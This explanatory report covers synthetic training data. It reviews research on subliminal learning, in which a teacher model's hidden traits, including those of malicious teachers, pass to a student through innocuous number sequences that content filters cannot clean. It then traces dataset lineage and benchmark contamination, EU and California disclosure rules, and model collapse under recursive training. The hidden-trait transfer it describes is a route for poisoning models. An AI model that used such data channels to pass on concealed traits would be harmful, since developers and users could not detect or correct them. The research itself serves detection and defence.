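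*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only a first step close to the shared starting point. Real training takes thousands of steps. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training on a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that had no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student saw only random noise and learned to imitate only the teacher's three extra outputs, yet it classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

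On average, the student's updates were almost at right angles to the direction that improves digit recognition (cosine 0.0075), but their small component in that direction was positive on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed this component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student imitated the extra outputs as well as before. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) conclude from a mathematical analysis in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that the number of extra outputs limits how much of the teacher's skill can pass through them.

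### Transfer between different models

A shared start makes transfer stronger but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the number experiment with small models whose starting parameters and pretraining data they could vary separately. They counted the students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, and measured how much these students had gained over their own controls.

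| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different start and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different start and data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance can't explain even the last row, but most of the cross-model gains are small. The largest gains in Pythia often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

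Differences between the teacher and student models did less to prevent transfer in on-policy distillation, where the student writes text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Much of the signal was explicit in the teacher's probabilities, which included those for animal names, though a developer who inspected only the text would see nothing about bears. Removing the animal names from the training signal sharply reduced transfer, and almost eliminated it between two Pythia models of different sizes.

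### The dispute over the cause

The theorem gives a reason for transfer but doesn't identify what changes inside a language model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked at activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it reads text. They averaged the difference that the trait prompt made to the teacher's activations. This average is a steering vector, a direction that can change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. They extracted a second vector from the change that fine-tuning made to the student, and the two vectors pointed in similar directions.

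They then removed the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers, and its students acquired almost none of the trait, although the system prompt was still there. When they added the vector to a model without the prompt, students trained on its numbers acquired the trait. Adding the student's vector to an untrained model made it express the trait, and undoing the student's change along that vector removed more than half of the behaviour. The vector also helped predict which traits would pass. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, adding the vector didn't change the model's preference for the animal, and students didn't acquire that preference either.

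Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied when the effect occurs. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, reduces the resources fine-tuning needs by freezing the original weights and learning a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices whose shared dimension, r, is called the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts about 66,000.

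Transfer was weak at very low LoRA ranks, peaked at intermediate ranks and declined at high ones. It disappeared under full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student was trained, under Qwen's default system prompt, on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. It mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under that prompt but in 12.9% without a system prompt. Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA settings.

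The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Blank and colleagues describe what the student learns, while Nief and colleagues describe the conditions needed for it to learn. Neither group found transfer under full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues also found that, at ranks below 64, the main direction of the LoRA correction reproduced most of the effect, which fits the idea of a single vector. The papers disagree about plain gradient descent. Nief and colleagues found that it transferred the trait. Blank and colleagues found that it did not, and argued that transfer requires an optimiser that scales each parameter's updates separately.

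Newer experiments contradict the claim that LoRA causes the effect. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that the peak in transfer at middle ranks came from using one learning rate for every rank, when low ranks need a higher one. With the rate tuned separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3%. But with 500,000 different sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the trait strongly. Plain gradient descent also worked with enough data. Tang and colleagues got transfer using full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent together, in a model of 160 million parameters.

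Feng and colleagues suggest that a fondness for cats is a simple change that explains all the sequences. A student with many free parameters, trained on few sequences, can memorise them instead. A low rank, a penalty on large changes or more data makes memorising harder and so favours the simple change. High-rank students acquired less of the fondness from 10,000 sequences repeated 40 times than from 25,800 different sequences seen twice.

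There is also evidence against the steering vector account. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) compared students of prompted teachers with students of teachers that had a steering vector added. Both groups acquired the preference, but only the students of steered teachers imitated a steering vector. This is an imperfect test of Blank and colleagues' account, because the reference vector came from requests to talk about an animal rather than from the teacher's own prompt. But Hadley and Gultepe also trained a vector directly on a prompted teacher's numbers, and it did not reliably transmit the trait. They used different models from Blank and colleagues, so a single vector may explain much of the effect in some models and little in others.

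### How far this reaches ordinary training

Full fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of examples is common, and Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning used 2.25 million. The other condition, that the data comes from a model with the same base as the student, is less common. Olmo 3's main teachers didn't share its base, but a developer meets the condition by using one version of a model to write data for another version with the same base.

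These experiments are still more favourable to transfer than most real training. The student usually trains only on the output of one teacher, which has been deliberately given a strong trait. Feng and colleagues also chose the learning rate that produced the most transfer, so their percentages are closer to a worst case than to a typical one. Most studies concern simple preferences, with exceptions such as the malicious teachers in the original study. Oskar Hollinsworth of the non-profit FAR.AI, who reviewed that study for *Nature*, told Live Science that accidents are more likely than deliberate misuse at the largest AI companies.

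### Related traits

A test for the teacher's exact trait can miss what the student learned. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers a favourite colour, animal or city and measured how much the student's probability of giving each of 30 possible answers rose. When the teacher's favourite colour was emerald, the student's probability of answering "green" rose more than its probability of answering "emerald".

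In 75% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. The teacher's trait still gained the most in the other 25%, compared with the roughly 3% expected by chance with 30 candidates. Transfer was also consistently stronger within groups of similar traits than between groups, so a developer worried about one trait should test for similar ones too.

Whether a student shows the teacher's trait also depends on the form of the question. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when asked for a story or everyday advice.

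### Putting a hidden trait into words

If a system prompt caused the pattern in the data, that prompt should also make the data easier to predict. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, prove that, with unlimited unfiltered data, no other prompt predicts it better than the one that generated it. Their method, SALVE, searches for such a prompt:

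1. Keep the model's weights fixed and train a "soft prompt", a list of 128 vectors that takes the place of a system prompt, to predict the data as well as possible.
2. Ask the same model to repeat its system prompt, so that it puts these vectors into words.
3. Build the text one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best predict the data.

Of 20 prompts recovered from number sequences, 18 named the right animal. The sequences came from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and one recovered prompt described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". An earlier method that also puts a soft prompt into words named the right animal in 17 prompts, while seven other prompt-search methods never named it.

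SALVE sometimes recovered the trait from data that hadn't passed it to the student, so the data contained information about the trait that the usual training didn't pick up. When Hu and colleagues trained the student differently, some models that had seemed immune acquired the trait. A dataset that doesn't pass a trait to one student may therefore still pass it to another.

### What content filters cannot remove

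A filter that removes wrong, harmful or off-topic items has nothing to remove in these experiments, because each item is an acceptable list of numbers. The signal consists of small shifts in which numbers the teacher picks. Tang and colleagues built artificial sequences by drawing numbers at random, matching only how often the teacher used each one. These sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models, so more of the signal in OLMo models lay in the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt.

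Deleting the tokens that most reveal a teacher's trait only partly prevents its transfer. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), five tokens per sequence accounted for about 70% of the measured difference between biased and neutral teachers. But *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) tested excluding from training the first token in each example at which the teacher departed from the base model. This reduced the measure of transfer from 2.0 to 1.1 with 10,000 examples, but only from 8.5 to 7.1 with 60,000. A developer also needs the base model to find these tokens.

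The shifts may have no hidden meaning. Hadley and Gultepe reasoned that if the trait passed through learned associations, such as cats having nine lives, random noise in the weights should obscure those associations and weaken transfer. When they added the same noise to teacher and student, transfer instead became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They tried only one kind of noise, so the result is suggestive rather than conclusive.

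Ordinary prose has more room for faint hints. Feng and colleagues discuss a related effect, phantom transfer, in which a teacher model answers everyday instructions and a judge model removes anything that hints at the teacher's preference. The trait still passes to models trained on the filtered data, even those from other model families. Later investigators found subtle traces that people and judge models could often identify, so better filters might catch some of them. Preference data can also carry hidden traits, and SALVE recovered some of them.

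Suppose a developer fine-tunes one copy of a model to be pushy for a sales product, then has that copy write arithmetic exercises to train the next version of the model (the student). Even if checks confirm that every sum is correct and no exercise tries to sell anything, the student could still become pushier. To judge that risk, the developer needs to know which model wrote the exercises, what base model it shares with the student, and what traits it had at the time. The developer can then have an unmodified copy write a second set of exercises, train another student on them, and compare how the two students respond to requests unrelated to arithmetic.

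## How datasets inherit from one another

Most new fine-tuning datasets reuse older ones, so a model can inherit a flaw from a dataset its developer never chose. Data lineage is the record of which earlier datasets a dataset was built from. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed this record for 83 widely used public datasets and every ancestor they could find.

### Five ways to reuse a dataset

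Li and colleagues sort the links between datasets into five types. What a new dataset can inherit depends on which parts of the old examples its creators keep.

| Method | What stays the same | Flaws that can carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting questions, as in Evol-Instruct | Topic and general form of the question | Missing topics |
| Adding a stronger model's reasoning | The question, word for word | Faulty questions, questions copied from tests |
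| Generating new examples from old ones | Often only the topic and format | A narrow range of tasks |
| Combining material from several sources | Parts of the original examples | Overlap between the sources |
| Copying all or part of a dataset | Everything | All of these, plus wrong answers |

A new teacher can therefore replace a wrong answer, but if the question came from a test, it is still a test question.

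### Drawing a lineage graph

In a lineage graph, each dataset is a point and each arrow runs from a source to a dataset made from it. Here is part of the ancestry of Fast-Math-R1-SFT, a collection of worked mathematics solutions:

- NuminaMath-CoT → OpenR1-Math-220k
- NuminaMath-CoT → OpenThoughts-114k
- OpenR1-Math-220k → Light-R1-SFTData
- OpenThoughts-114k → Light-R1-SFTData
- OpenR1-Math-220k → Fast-Math-R1-SFT
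- Light-R1-SFTData → Fast-Math-R1-SFT

Three routes lead from NuminaMath-CoT to Fast-Math-R1-SFT, so the same problem could reach it three times. A dataset with no known source is called a root. In the full graph, NuminaMath-CoT comes from older collections, so it only looks like a root here.

Creators describe their sources in papers, blog posts, code repositories and pages on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing datasets. Li and colleagues had language models read all of this:

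1. A program checks that the dataset is on Hugging Face and came out in 2020 or later.
2. GPT-5.1 reads the dataset's page and finds links to other documents, which Gemini 2.5 Flash fetches and summarises.
3. GPT-5.1 lists the datasets that the creators used, leaving out any they mention only for comparison or testing. It gives each link a type, a confidence level and supporting evidence.
4. Gemini 2.5 Pro merges the lists, matches informal names to exact Hugging Face entries and drops any source newer than the dataset supposedly made from it. The program then traces each remaining source in the same way.

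People reviewed the low-confidence links, so mistakes the models made with high confidence could remain. Where a page says only that one dataset is "based on" another, the models may record the new dataset as a direct copy by default. They also can't find a source that a dataset's creators left out. Li and colleagues report no error rate, but some mistakes are visible. The graph dates FineWeb to September 2021, although Hugging Face released it in 2024. It also treats GPT4-LLM-Cleaned as a root, although it is a cleaned version of GPT-4-LLM, whose creators had GPT-4 answer Alpaca's instructions.

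### Deep chains and wide collections

Starting from the 83 datasets, the search found 430 datasets and 971 links. Mathematics datasets had an average of 2.92 generations of ancestors, compared with 1.05 for general-purpose datasets. The most reused mathematics source, the MATH collection of competition problems, was a direct source for 19 other datasets, and GSM8K was a direct source for 14. Both collections include problems meant for training, so reusing them isn't a fault in itself. But an error in one of them could spread to many datasets whose creators believe they are using separate sources.

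General-purpose datasets more often gather many sources in one step. Four large collections (FineWeb, xP3, the Aya Collection and P3) account for 314 of the 971 links, about a third.

An earlier analysis from the same laboratory, *OpenDataArena* (2025), used nearly the same method. It started from 70 datasets that had done well on the laboratory's own leaderboard and found 411 datasets and 941 links. This network is similar in size to the one in the later analysis but differs in its depths.

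| Field | Average depth, Li and colleagues | Share of roots, Li and colleagues | Average depth, *OpenDataArena* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.92 | 38% | 5.18 |
| Code | 2.12 | 44% | 4.15 |
| Science | 2.82 | 48% | 3.71 |
| General | 1.05 | 68% | 4.83 |

Neither paper explains the difference. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues averaged over every dataset in a field, including roots, which have a depth of zero. If so, the average for datasets with ancestors would be 1.05/0.32, or about 3.3, for general-purpose data and 2.92/0.62, or about 4.7, for mathematics. Mathematics would still have longer chains, but by a much smaller ratio than in the headline figures. Another possible reason is that *OpenDataArena* started from high-scoring datasets, which may be more elaborate than merely popular ones.

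Li and colleagues also found that new general-purpose roots fell from 41 in 2024 to 5 in 2025, which they take as a sign that the collection of new general text has levelled off. Over the same period, mathematics datasets made from other datasets rose from 18 to 33. Part of the fall in new roots is probably an artefact, because the graph includes a root only if it is among the 83 starting datasets or someone has already built on it, and creators had had little time to build on anything released in 2025.

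A root can be written by a language model. The graph records only links between datasets, so a dataset that a model wrote without using an earlier dataset counts as a root, such as a Magpie dataset generated with Llama 3. The number of roots is therefore a poor measure of how much new human writing enters the system.

### Duplicates

When two sources share an ancestor, merging them can duplicate examples. Suppose dataset A has 100,000 examples, and dataset B has the same ones plus 100,000 others. Merging them gives 300,000 examples, but only 200,000 distinct ones. A's examples make up two thirds of the merged data, instead of half if the duplicates were removed, so any bias in A has more influence on the student.

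Li and colleagues counted an example as a duplicate only if its instruction, input and output all matched another's exactly. In 17 of the 83 datasets, more than 1% of examples were duplicates. The highest rate was 46.48%, in open-instruct-v1, an instruction collection from 2023. The rate was 5.30% in Fast-Math-R1-SFT, which drew on OpenR1-Math-220k both directly and through Light-R1-SFTData.

The paper attributes the highest rate to open-instruct-v1 including both Self-Instruct and Alpaca, which it describes as a superset of Self-Instruct. This explanation is doubtful because, as *An Overview of Instruction Tuning Data* describes, Alpaca's creators used the Self-Instruct method to generate new examples, so the two datasets should have few exact examples in common. Most of the duplicates probably have another source.

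Python-Code-23k-ShareGPT also fits the explanation badly. It has a duplication rate of 19.89%, yet the same paper lists it as a root, meaning a dataset with no sources. If it has none, overlapping sources can't have caused the duplicates. Either the graph lacks a link or the dataset's creators introduced the repetition themselves.

Developers can easily remove duplicates once they look for them. Li and colleagues recommend deduplicating right after merging datasets and choosing sources that don't share an ancestor. Exact matching can't find paraphrases, so a lineage graph is more useful for those because it still connects a rewritten dataset to its source.

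### Test questions that spread

Researchers call training data contaminated when it includes questions from a benchmark, because the benchmark can't fairly measure a model trained on them. Two mathematics datasets, DeepScaleR and Big-Math, include questions taken from Omni-MATH, a benchmark of 4,406 olympiad problems. DeepScaleR contains 79.48% of the problems and Big-Math 57.97%. Caco-1.3M, which draws on both datasets, contains 1,672 of the problems, or 37.95%, although Omni-MATH is not one of its direct sources.

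These percentages are shares of the benchmark. The 1,672 questions are about 0.13% of Caco's 1.3 million examples, so a person reading a random sample would probably miss them.

Contamination can pass through several generations of datasets. Open-Platypus contains 564 of the 799 questions in TheoremQA, a test of university-level mathematics and science. OpenHermes-2.5, made partly from Open-Platypus, contains 498, and AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, made partly from OpenHermes-2.5, contains 371. Olmo 3's developers also used OpenHermes-2.5 to train their web-page classifier.

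Li and colleagues report 19 contaminated datasets, but their detailed results list 19 pairs of a dataset and a benchmark, which cover only 15 distinct datasets. These counts include only exact matches, so they leave out reworded test questions.

A link in the graph doesn't prove that test questions passed along it. For example, the graph connects Omni-MATH to a small dataset called LIMO through DeepScaleR, but LIMO is not among the datasets with a measured leak. Questions can also arrive by a route missing from the graph. Both recorded routes from Omni-MATH to Fast-Math-R1-SFT go through Light-R1-SFTData, which contains 122 of the questions, but Fast-Math-R1-SFT contains 214. Unless formatting differences hid some matches, at least 92 questions came from somewhere else. The graph is therefore best used to decide which datasets to check, and those datasets must still be compared directly with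 the benchmark.

Neither study measured how much contamination raises scores, but it could affect dataset rankings such as the leaderboard in *OpenDataArena*, which is based on training the same models on each dataset and testing them. AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled came first in mathematics, where it raised Qwen 2.5 7B's average by 37.7 points, and third in code, where it raised the average by 18.5. *OpenDataArena* attributes these results to the breadth of the dataset's sources. But the mathematics tests include Omni-MATH, and AM-Thinking contains 28.94% of its questions. The code tests include LiveCodeBench, and AM-Thinking contains 44.55% of the questions in the version that Li and colleagues checked.

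If each of the nine mathematics tests and four code tests counts equally, memorising those questions could add at most 3.2 points to the mathematics average and 11.1 points to the code average. Leaked questions therefore can't explain most of the gain in mathematics, but they could explain more than half of the gain in code. Retraining without them would show how much they contributed. Until someone does that, a developer who uses a contaminated dataset should leave the affected benchmark out of the evaluation, as Li and colleagues recommend.

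### Sampling from root datasets

If repeated reuse narrows the range of questions, a developer could use the root datasets and skip those made from them. Li and colleagues tried this. They started with the graph's 212 roots and dropped those that nobody had reused, those on niche subjects and those not in question-and-answer form, which left 31 datasets with about 8.7 million examples. After removing non-English items, very long or short ones, and exact and near duplicates, they had 570,000 instructions.

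They measured diversity with the Vendi score, a version of the effective number that counts similar instructions as partly the same. The new dataset scored 452. OpenHermes-2.5, which has 615,000 examples, scored 438. A mixture of 939,000 examples for Tülu 3, an earlier model from the makers of Olmo 3, scored 376.

The margin over OpenHermes-2.5 is only about 3%, and the sampling may not have caused it. Filtering and deduplication removed more than 90% of the examples from the roots, but the paper describes no such cleaning of the comparison datasets. A fairer test would apply the same filtering and deduplication to a random selection from the whole graph.

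Li and colleagues did not train a model on the new dataset, so they showed only that diversity improved. Greater diversity might not help every model. OpenThoughts3 scored just 133, yet it came from experiments in which Guha and colleagues found that a few good sources of questions worked better than many.

Going back to the root datasets doesn't guarantee clean data either. One of the 31 is a collection of American Invitational Mathematics Examination problems from 1983 to 2024. *OpenDataArena* and many others use the 2024 problems as a test, and the steps that Li and colleagues describe don't include removing test questions.

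### What developers must disclose

Tracing a dataset's lineage depends on what its creators choose to document, but EU law now requires some disclosure. Under the European Union's AI Act, anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must publish a summary of its training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this requirement applies to models released since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

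The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to say whether they generated training data with AI, or had someone do so for them, and to name any general-purpose models on the market that produced it. The requirement covers distillation and AI feedback in reinforcement learning. It excludes models that clean or enrich data, so a classifier that filters web pages probably doesn't count.

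Much of the data in the lineage graphs would go unnamed on the form. Public datasets belong in a different part of it, even if a model wrote them, and developers need to name one only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type used in training. They can describe smaller datasets in general terms. For a model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of public text, as many as in Olmo 3's pretraining, the threshold is 165 billion tokens. Caco-1.3M would reach it only if its examples averaged about 127,000 tokens each. The form also has no field for a dataset's ancestors.

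OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as generators of text, images, audio and video, along with "specialized internal and third-party models" that it doesn't identify. The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl. An outsider can learn from the summary that Astra's training data came partly from its predecessors, but not how much of the data they generated or which stage of training used it. The link to its predecessors matters because models can pass on hidden traits, and because a model may be judged by one it is related to.

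California's law is broader in some ways but less specific about the models that generate data. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and, according to CADE's *California implements training data transparency rules for generative AI systems*, covers systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. The law firm Goodwin (2025) lists the use of synthetic data among the items developers must document. Goodwin (2026) later judged that OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements seemed designed to comply without revealing details of individual datasets. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) mentions datasets made with "synthetic distilled data", but its section on sources doesn't name the models used to make them.

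Compliance in Europe is uneven. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that summaries were hard to find and often vague, including about synthetic data. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

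By early December, AIAL's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to need a summary but had none. GPT-6 Astra's summary received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The only summary to receive an A+ for both covers two small models that the French company Pleias trained on SYNTH, its fully synthetic corpus.

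## What happens when a model is retrained on its own output

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on text that earlier GPT models wrote. When developers repeat this process over many generations, errors too small to matter in one round can add up. Researchers call the resulting deterioration model collapse, although they disagree about what counts as collapse.

### Refitting a bell curve

In the simplest example, the model is a bell curve rather than a neural network. We draw n values from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then fit a new curve to them, using their average m as its mean and their average squared distance from m as its variance. We then draw n new values from the fitted curve, discard the old ones and fit again.

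The fitted curve tends to be too narrow because m lies in the middle of the sample, not at the true mean. The average squared distance from m equals the average squared distance from μ minus (m − μ)². The expected squared distance from μ is σ², and the expected value of (m − μ)² is σ²/n. The expected variance of the fitted curve is therefore

σ² − σ²/n = σ²(1 − 1/n).

Each round multiplies the expected variance by the same factor, so with n = 100 about 37% of it remains after 100 rounds. Rare content disappears long before common content does. About one draw in 370 from the original curve lies more than three standard deviations from the centre, but only about one in 1.4 million lies that far out once the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value.

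Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead of n when they estimate a variance, which removes this bias. The expected variance then stays at σ², but only because a minority of runs with very large variances raise the average. In a typical run, the variance still falls to about 36% of σ² after 100 rounds. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance eventually shrinks to zero with probability 1. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) reports that this takes roughly n rounds.

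Words can disappear in the same way. Suppose a word makes up one in a million words of a corpus, and a model with exactly the right probabilities generates a million words. The word has a 37% chance of never appearing, in which case a new model that set its probabilities by counting words in that output would never produce it. Suresh and colleagues found that the number of rounds before a word disappears grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original corpus.

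Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare content early collapse. In late collapse, the output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less. For a model that only counts words, late collapse is extremely slow. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, calculate that the expected number of rounds before a single outcome remains is proportional to the size of the dataset times its entropy. With today's corpora, that would take trillions of models trained in succession. Real language models also make errors that more data does not remove, because a network may be unable to represent the data exactly and training may not find the best fit.

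### Replacing the data or keeping it

Now suppose that the variance is known and only the mean has to be estimated. Averaging n values gives an error e whose expected square is σ²/n. If each round replaces the data, the new values are centred on the previous estimate, so after t rounds the estimate is

m_t = μ + e₀ + e₁ + … + e_t,

where e₀ comes from the original data. The errors are independent and average zero, so their expected squares add up to (t + 1)σ²/n, which grows without limit.

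If all the data is kept, the pool before round t contains t batches with an overall average of m_(t−1). The new batch has an average of m_(t−1) + e_t and makes up 1/(t + 1) of the enlarged pool. The new estimate is therefore

m_t = m_(t−1) + e_t/(t + 1),

and its expected squared error is

(σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/(t + 1)²).

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are. Each new error counts for less because its batch is a smaller part of the pool. The table compares several ways of making the tenth estimate.

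| Data behind the tenth estimate | Expected squared error (multiples of σ²/n) |
|---|---|
| n values from the latest model, replaced each round | 10 |
| 10n values from the latest model, after batches that grew by n each round | 2.93 |
| n real values and nine generated batches, all kept | 1.55 |
| The n real values alone | 1 |
| 10n real values | 0.1 |

Keeping the data stops the error from growing without limit, but the generated values contain no new information about μ. The estimate is 55% worse than one that ignores the generated values, and more than 15 times worse than one from the same number of real values.

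Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved the π²/6 bound for linear regression. Earlier work had shown that the error in linear regression grows steadily under replacement. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extended the bound to a large family of standard statistical models. Replacement can also be safe if the batches grow fast enough. In the example, the errors add up to less than 2σ²/n if each batch is twice as large as the last. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, proved for regression and bell curves that collapse occurs unless the data grows fast enough or is kept.

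### What happened to language models

The dispute over replacement began with experiments that Shumailov and colleagues released in 2023 and published in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each 64-token block of the training text, the model then generated the next 64 tokens. The output formed a dataset of the same size, which they used to train the next model.

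Shumailov and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower for a better model. Fine-tuning on the real articles had reduced it from 115 to 34. When later rounds used no original text, performance worsened "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of 20 to 28 points. Schaeffer and colleagues read the 2023 results as a rise that levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model, which fits the smaller change. When each round included a random 10% of the original data, Shumailov and colleagues found only minor degradation.

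Some of the text deteriorated badly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later generations wrote more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, along with some that it would almost never have written.

The researchers' use of beam search to generate text may have contributed to this. Beam search looks for the most probable continuations instead of sampling at random, so rare wording was probably scarce in the first generated dataset.

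Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacement with accumulation, which means keeping all the data. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. Each model generated a new dataset as large as the original. The table shows the loss on held-out stories.

| Model | First model | Fourth model, data kept | Fourth model, data replaced | Tenth model, data replaced |
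|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Same, text generated at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | Not tested |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | Not tested |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | Not tested |

Replacement raised the loss in every case. Enlarging the replacement datasets to match the accumulated ones helped, but the fourth GPT-2 model still had a loss of 2.18. Four rounds at temperature 0.3, which makes the model pick its most likely tokens more often, did more damage than ten rounds at temperature 1.

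With accumulation, the loss fell slightly, although the bell-curve calculation predicts a small rise. This is probably because the fourth model was trained on four times as much text as the first. In a test with a fifth of the stories, accumulation lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28 by the fourth model. Three passes over the same original stories alone gave a loss of 1.99, and one pass over the full original collection gave 1.82. Accumulation prevented deterioration, but adding generated stories helped much less than adding original ones.

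GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much rare human writing would survive. The generated text was also not filtered between rounds.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar contrast in two other kinds of generative model. Accumulation kept the error roughly constant for a model of molecular shapes. The error of a model of human faces still rose under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement, and details such as glasses became rarer in its images.

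### Eight meanings of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. For linear regression, they worked out whether collapse occurs under each definition.

| Definition of collapse | Data kept | Data replaced |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophic rise in error | No | Yes |
| Any rise in error compared with real data alone | Yes | Yes |
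| Error that grows without limit | No | Yes |
| Variance that shrinks towards zero | No | No |
| A change in how error falls as data grows | Yes | Yes |
| Distinct groups in the data that vanish or merge | No | No |
| Loss of rare cases | No | No |
| Output unlike any real data | No | No |

Accumulation keeps the error bounded but higher than with real data alone, so the model collapses under the second definition but not the third. Variance doesn't shrink even under replacement, because this version of regression adds the same amount of noise in every round.

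The same disagreement arose over an image model trained on faces. Its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the levelling off as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

Even for a bell curve, the choice of variance formula can determine whether the error stays bounded. When both the mean and the variance are estimated, the expected squared error of the mean grows without limit if the variance formula divides by n − 1. If it divides by n, this expected error never exceeds σ², because the narrowing curve makes each new error smaller. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues against relying on such averages, since a developer trains only one series of models. It defines collapse by the probability that a single series ends up far from the truth.

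Researchers still had no general definition of collapse by the end of 2025, according to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025). The choice of definition matters because different failures harm different people. A search company may worry most about invented facts, while speakers of a minority dialect are harmed more when rare text disappears.

Schaeffer and colleagues don't expect error to rise catastrophically or without limit in pretraining, because developers keep old data and improve their filters. But they expect models to lose some rare content, though they can't say how much. Two of the four researchers also worked on the accumulation experiments, so they are not neutral in this dispute. Their premise that developers keep old data is still sound for pretraining, since new web crawls don't erase old ones. It is weaker for fine-tuning, where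 a developer may replace a whole set of answers with a newer model's answers.

### When keeping the data is not enough

The π²/6 bound assumes that errors are random and tend to cancel. Suppose instead that every generator shifts the mean by the same small amount b, in the same direction. Under replacement, the shift after 100 rounds is 100b. If all the data is kept, it is

b(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101),

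or about 4.2b. This sum has no upper limit, so accumulation slows the drift without stopping it.

Generating text at a temperature other than 1 introduces a consistent error of this kind. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier theoretical result for models that choose from a fixed list of outcomes, as a language model chooses tokens. If data accumulates but no new human data is added, the model very probably ends up either choosing one outcome almost always or choosing all outcomes almost equally often. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw no such damage at temperature 0.3 when they kept the data, but they reported only four rounds.

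Even a small share of generated data can limit what a model gains from a larger dataset. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), whose theory concerns regression, argues that the harm persists unless the generated share itself shrinks towards zero. The bell curve shows how this can happen. Suppose that 1% of a million values come from a model whose mean is wrong by half a standard deviation. The expected squared error of the overall average is about

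σ²/1,000,000 + (0.01 × 0.5σ)² = 0.000026σ².

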